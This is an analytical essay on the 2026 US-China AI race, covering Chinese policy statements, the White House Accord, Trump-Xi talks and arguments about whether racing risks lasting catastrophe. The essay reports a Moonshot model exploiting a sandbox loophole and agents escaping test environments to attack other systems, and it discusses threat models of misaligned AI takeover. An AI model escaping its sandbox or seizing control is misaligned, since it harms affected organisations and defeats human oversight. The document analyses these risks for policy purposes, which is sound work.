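What these companies think they are racing towards also matters. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they expect less from winning than some Americans do, and probably worry less about losing control. Modest expectations don't guarantee restraint, since a 5% risk and an ordinary prize were enough for a prisoner's dilemma in the worked example. But a government that shared these expectations would have less reason to consider a preventive attack, because it would not expect losing the race to mean permanent defeat.

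Official Chinese documents express more concern than the companies do. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for monitoring whether it could exceed human control. China also released the framework in English, which a Bloomberg columnist takes as a sign that it was aimed at Western readers.

The strongest warning came on 16 November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The wording is also ambiguous,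 since some Chinese readers take the term translated as "explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

At the World Internet Conference in November, Chinese Premier Li Qiang urged other countries to ensure that humans remain in control of intelligent machines, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). He also opposed a "digital iron curtain". Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

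The state-run press has been more scornful. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* ridicules a New York Times article that predicted China would panic about AI and restrict its own companies. It contrasts China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow" development. The piece contains no sign that Beijing is preparing the public for a pause, though a newspaper article is not government policy.

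Chinese companies are therefore pursuing self-improving AI, but these statements are not evidence of a state programme to reach it before the United States. Such a programme could be secret, so the lack of any mention of it is only weak evidence that none exists. China's public position is that it should develop AI quickly and keep it under control, which is close to what Trump says about American AI.

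Incidents might change that position. The Bloomberg column mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". The column also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox (a closed test environment) during cybersecurity tests. If visible failures caused the American pauses, similar failures in China could lead to pauses there, even without an agreement.

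### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, Hindustan Times reports.

The one-page text describes four layers of control. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for each layer, according to a White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

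| Layer | What it should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
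| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

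The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards and penalties for financial audits.

None of the four layers sets a minimum amount of money, staff or computing power for safety, or limits the speed of development, so the race continues in Gan's model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

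The accord fits the prediction that competitors will accept a measure if it burdens them little and also applies to their rivals. It is weak evidence that they would accept anything more burdensome. Many of the companies already had safety teams, and Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group in 2023. The external audits could still matter, particularly if auditors are free to publish what they find. By the end of January, outsiders should be able to see which companies have met the deadlines.

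The government can also pressure the companies under existing law. In October 2026, Trump created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how liability law could apply to the companies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Their governments described the wider talks differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, as The Express Tribune reported. Officials had yet to settle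 the details of the channel when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The two sides also gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and Global Times repeated its account. The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific in an interview quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

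According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. The agreement would also need definitions, because a human who has ten seconds to approve an attack is involved in the decision but may have little influence over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He supports clear limits, because commanders under wartime pressure might otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

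Neither government announced a limit on computing power, research speed or the automation of AI research, so the talks are far from producing a mutual slowdown. Their main use for now is to reduce the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, and even that depends on both sides being willing to talk during a crisis. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Pentagon tried to use an existing crisis line, but Beijing declined to talk.

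An incident channel also does not solve the commitment problem. Neither president has offered a credible promise about what his country would do with a lead. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Export controls on AI chips were still in dispute, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

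## The argument that racing risks lasting catastrophe

Neglected safety work and attacks on a rival's data centres would be dangerous even if the world later recovered from the damage. A stronger claim is that an AI race could do harm that never ends. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Automated research could soon produce AI systems that escape human control or give whoever controls them a decisive advantage.
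2. Rivalry makes states go ahead with less safety than they would choose if they had no rival.
3. Less safety makes loss of control, a great-power war or permanent domination by a few people materially more likely.
4. Nobody could undo these outcomes.

The premises don't have to be certain. Suppose someone gives the first a 50% chance, and the second an 80% chance if the first is true. They also think the missing safety adds 15 percentage points to the chance of one of the three outcomes, and that the outcome would be permanent in 80% of cases. On these estimates, the race adds about 4.8 points to the chance of a lasting catastrophe (0.5 × 0.8 × 15 × 0.8). A sceptic who halves all four numbers gets 0.3 points.

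Three papers make the argument at length. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it self-defeating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. The last two papers share two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

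### Extinction and entrenched rule

The fourth premise makes the harm long-term. People usually recover from even enormous disasters. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, but the world's population was larger in 1950 than in 1940. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, so an event can meet their definition even if humanity later recovers. A great-power war fits the fourth premise least well, because survivors could rebuild unless the war killed nearly everyone or left one power permanently in control.

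Extinction is permanent by definition, but people can disagree about how likely it is and how much weight to give to generations that would never be born.

Entrenched rule, in which one person or group keeps power indefinitely, needs more argument. Dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, when soldiers refused orders, when the population revolted or when a foreign enemy won. AI could weaken each of these checks. Automated police and soldiers might never refuse an order, AI systems could carry on a ruler's policies after the ruler's death, and a decisive advantage would remove foreign enemies. *AI acceleration*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's work, compares such rule to extinction, because oppression that faced no internal or external threat would end human potential.

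Entrenchment is a matter of degree, and a regime can do long-run harm without lasting forever. This is the reply to the best objection, which is that no regime has lasted forever and nobody can forecast politics centuries ahead. If a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, it lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.1%, it would last 1,000 years on average.

Some outcomes lie between the two. AI systems that nobody could correct might leave people alive but powerless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention a milder possibility, in which hasty development locks in poor values and leaves the world permanently worse than it could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this a *mistopia*.

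### Why the reasons for racing also count against it

Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions behind the race and ask what follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The second is that rational, well-informed states put survival first.

If a rival shares these beliefs, it will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the United States to avoid this, and find a problem with each:

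- The rival might not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.
- The rival might expect to win. But then the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a further dilemma. If the rival can steal the American research, it keeps up and the race achieves little. If it can't, it has more reason to use force.

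If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could defeat every army. The system would also have to improve very fast to give such an advantage, since slower progress would let rivals keep up or intervene, and fast improvement gives developers less time to adapt their methods of control.

Even an AI system that stays under human control could end the democracy that built it. The few people in charge of it, perhaps at one company or in one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. An AI system that put the constitution above its operators' orders might prevent this. But designing one would take public debate and legal work, and a fast, secret project leaves little room for either.

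This reasoning works well against someone who accepts both assumptions, but less well against someone who just wants the United States to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. The argument also shows that the dangers grow with the value of winning, but not that they grow faster.

One of their own examples illustrates this gap. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, resulting in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead.

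Katzke and Futerman reply that the 20% isn't fixed, because China would also prefer that nobody built superintelligence. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 1 in 9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with a similar game after adding the benefits of cooperation to their earlier payoffs. Mutual restraint is now worth 5 and racing alone 3, which raises the threshold to 1 in 3. They warn readers to rely on the order of the payoffs and not on the numbers, but the comparison shows that two states need less trust in each other when they gain more from mutual restraint.

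### Whether AI could become so powerful

James Fearon also objects to the first premise. He asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This example shows that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine, but not how likely the threat from superintelligence is.

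Rendall and colleagues rely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts for the likelihood. The survey's forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and 40% of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These are opinions, and the second figure covers AI that seeks power, whether or not it gets it. There is some direct evidence from 2026, when agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. But those agents were still far too weak to resist people for long, and doubts about explosive growth in AI research apply here too.

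Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have their own doubts about a decisive advantage. If AI advances through a series of small steps, a state with level 30 systems might easily dominate one with level 15 systems but not one with level 29 systems. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. An intelligence explosion could produce a larger gap, but would also make it more likely that no human government controlled the result.

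These doubts weaken the argument less than they may seem to, because its first premise holds if either of its two dangers is real. Even if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, people could still lose control of it, and states would have less to gain by racing. A sceptic who rejects both dangers can reject the argument, but must also reject the usual reason for racing, which is to gain a decisive advantage.

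### Whether rivalry is to blame

Developers might neglect safety just as much without a foreign rival, because customers, investors and curiosity also give them reasons to work fast. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the superpowers are racing to superintelligence at all. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

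They answer their own objection by arguing that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. That makes the second premise a warning about a race that governments could still avoid. Evidence from the companies supports the premise more directly, since Anthropic's conditions for pausing now refer to its lead over competitors. But this evidence mostly concerns rivalry between companies, which an agreement between governments might not end.

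Rendall and colleagues also point to the *unilateralist's curse*: if several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose five governments put the risk of a new system at 2%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%, and each would proceed if it thought the risk was below 5%. Four would hold back, but the fifth would build the system. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably lack the chips to build a dangerous system now, though cheaper computing would change that. The curse doesn't depend on rivalry, since an actor who underestimates the risk would go ahead even without a competitor. Ending a race would therefore reduce the pressure to take risks but wouldn't remove the curse.

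### How haste adds to the danger

A common defence of racing is that safety researchers need the newest systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing capability research might gain little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but give three reasons to think racing would still make the world less safe.

First, developers have to be able to stop. In a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Suppose a laboratory can handle systems up to level 10, and its tests show that the next one will be at level 12. The warning may prevent a disaster if the laboratory can wait, but it is nearly useless if the laboratory has to release the system anyway to keep up. A large part of safety research produces such warnings, through tests for dangerous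 abilities, forecasts, and audits that look for hidden aims. A race therefore lowers the value of safety research that laboratories have already paid for.

The second is time. If racing doubles the speed of development, an AI system that researchers could have studied and used for 12 months is out of date after six. They get the same series of systems but do less work with each before the next one arrives.

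The third is that many of the dangers aren't technical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and an unintended, gradual transfer of power to AI. Reliable alignment removes only the first. If each of the five had an independent 3% chance, the total would be about 14%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 11.5%. Laws, treaties and public debate would have to deal with much of the rest, and there are limits to how much these can speed up to match AI research.

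The five dangers probably aren't independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if misaligned takeover were unrealistic, misuse might become more likely, because people could then rely on the AI to carry out harmful orders. Solving one problem could therefore reduce the total risk by less than it would if the risks simply added up.

All of this supports the third premise's claim that haste raises the chance of extinction or entrenched rule, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of haste adds.

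### The case for going faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster technological progress can make a lasting catastrophe less likely. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is the essayist who argued for an American lead. Their starting point is that halting progress isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists, because a constant hazard, however small, will almost certainly lead to a catastrophe eventually.

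If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the total risk depends on how long the world spends at each dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous stretch takes 20 years at the present pace, with a hazard of 2% a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. At twice the pace, the stretch takes ten years and the chance is 18%.

They call this *state risk*, which corresponds to state hazard in Gan's model. *Transition risk*, like Gan's step hazard, comes from developing something new. The result then depends on how strongly the hazard responds to speed:

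| How the hazard changes with the speed of progress | Chance of catastrophe at the present pace | Chance at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 33% | 18% |
| With the square root of speed | 33% | 25% |
| In proportion to speed | 33% | 33% |
| With the square of speed | 33% | 55% |

If the hazard is proportional to speed, going twice as fast doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Speed adds to the risk only if the hazard rises more than proportionally, for example because ten risky experiments at once are more dangerous than ten in a row. In that case, the safest pace may be limited, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

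Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall as people give up some consumption to reduce it. They call this a *Kuznets curve*, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. Faster growth makes the safe period arrive sooner. Expecting growth also makes survival more valuable, which is a reason to spend more on safety immediately. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

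This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks that slower is always safer. It applies to an AI race only if AI speeds up technology across the board, the hazard does not rise much faster than the speed of progress, and policymakers strike the right balance between consumption and safety. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a race. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, includes an objection by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, that the model treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world. In a race, each competitor ignores much of the harm it might do to the others. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves list sufficiently extreme policy failures among the cases in which acceleration typically raises risk.

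Faster technological progress also increases the risk of catastrophe if safety measures don't improve faster along with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazards add up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazards add up without limit and catastrophe is certain. The laws and treaties that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider necessary may be policies of this kind. Delay is also worthwhile in Gan's model, because safety knowledge builds up over time.

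*Summary*, a digest of a paper by David Thorstad, reports his objection that an earlier version of the case for speed made consumption the source of risk, while the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. The 2025 version partly meets this objection by making the hazard depend on technology. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinking of AGI, suspects that the case fails if the peak of danger is high enough. A higher peak alone doesn't change the result, because halving the time spent there halves the accumulated hazard at any height. The commenter's more promising suggestion is that people could lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

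Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result has no bearing on whether to slow particular parts of AI development or how strictly to regulate the use of AI. A government could therefore accept their case, advance medical and industrial technology as fast as possible, and still slow the automated research used to build more powerful AI.

### When the rival's victory is the catastrophe

Some people accept all four premises and still want to race, because they think a rival's victory would be a lasting catastrophe too. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable. A state that holds back lowers the risk of losing control of AI but raises the risk that its rival wins.

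Suppose that racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, given that people keep control of the AI. It also raises the chance of loss of control from 10% to 20%. Count loss of control as a loss of 1, the state's own victory as 0 and the rival's victory as r. The expected losses are:

- holding back: 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.50 × r) = 0.10 + 0.45r
- racing: 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30 × r) = 0.20 + 0.24r

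Racing raises the chance of loss of control by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance that the rival wins by 21 points. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if r is above 10 ÷ 21, meaning the rival's victory must be at least about 48% as bad as loss of control.

This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | How bad the rival's victory must be, compared with loss of control |
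|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Racing raises loss of control to only 15% | 26% |
| Racing raises loss of control to 30% | 83% |
| Racing raises the chance of winning to only 60% | 77% |
| Racing raises the chance of winning to 90% | 27% |
| Racing also brings a 5% chance of a war as bad as loss of control | 63% |
| The rival responds by racing, which returns the chance of winning to 50% | 200% |

The last row matters most to critics of racing. If the rival responds in kind, the state has doubled the chance of loss of control and gained almost nothing, so racing would be worthwhile only if the rival's victory were twice as bad as loss of control. If the rival has an even chance of responding, the threshold is 77%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think no real rival is that certain to race, and that a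 state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

The value of r depends partly on whose interests count. Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded state considers subjection to a rival as bad as human extinction, so r is 1 and racing pays off in the original example. By racing, that state would accept a 44% chance of one disaster or the other to avoid a 55% chance. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, an attitude that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

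Someone who cares about humanity as a whole would usually choose a lower r if loss of control means extinction. A rival that won might not be able to dominate the world, or might not want to. Even if it did, its rule might end or soften, and people living under it could still have lives worth living. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival's victory leads to permanent domination, which would destroy 80% of the value of the future. Then r is 0.4, which is too low to justify racing. Loss of control could leave people alive, which would make it less bad and raise r. A person who thought permanent tyranny worse than extinction could have an r above 1.

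In the example, the state's own victory is also harmless. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, as Katzke and Futerman also fear. Suppose victory leads to domestic tyranny 5% of the time if the state holds back and 20% of the time if it races, since a race would require more secrecy and haste. If this tyranny is as bad as the rival's victory, the threshold rises from 48% to 83%. The case for racing therefore depends on the winner staying free as well as on the rival being dangerous.

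Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share solutions to alignment even with rivals, because no state wants another to lose control of superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help whichever side won, but it could also make racing more attractive. If it halved the chance of loss of control, from 10% to 5% for holding back and from 20% to 10% for racing, a state would race if it considered the rival's victory more than about 24% as bad as loss of control, down from 48%. A state that put the figure at 40% would switch from holding back to racing, and the chance of loss of control would remain 10%.
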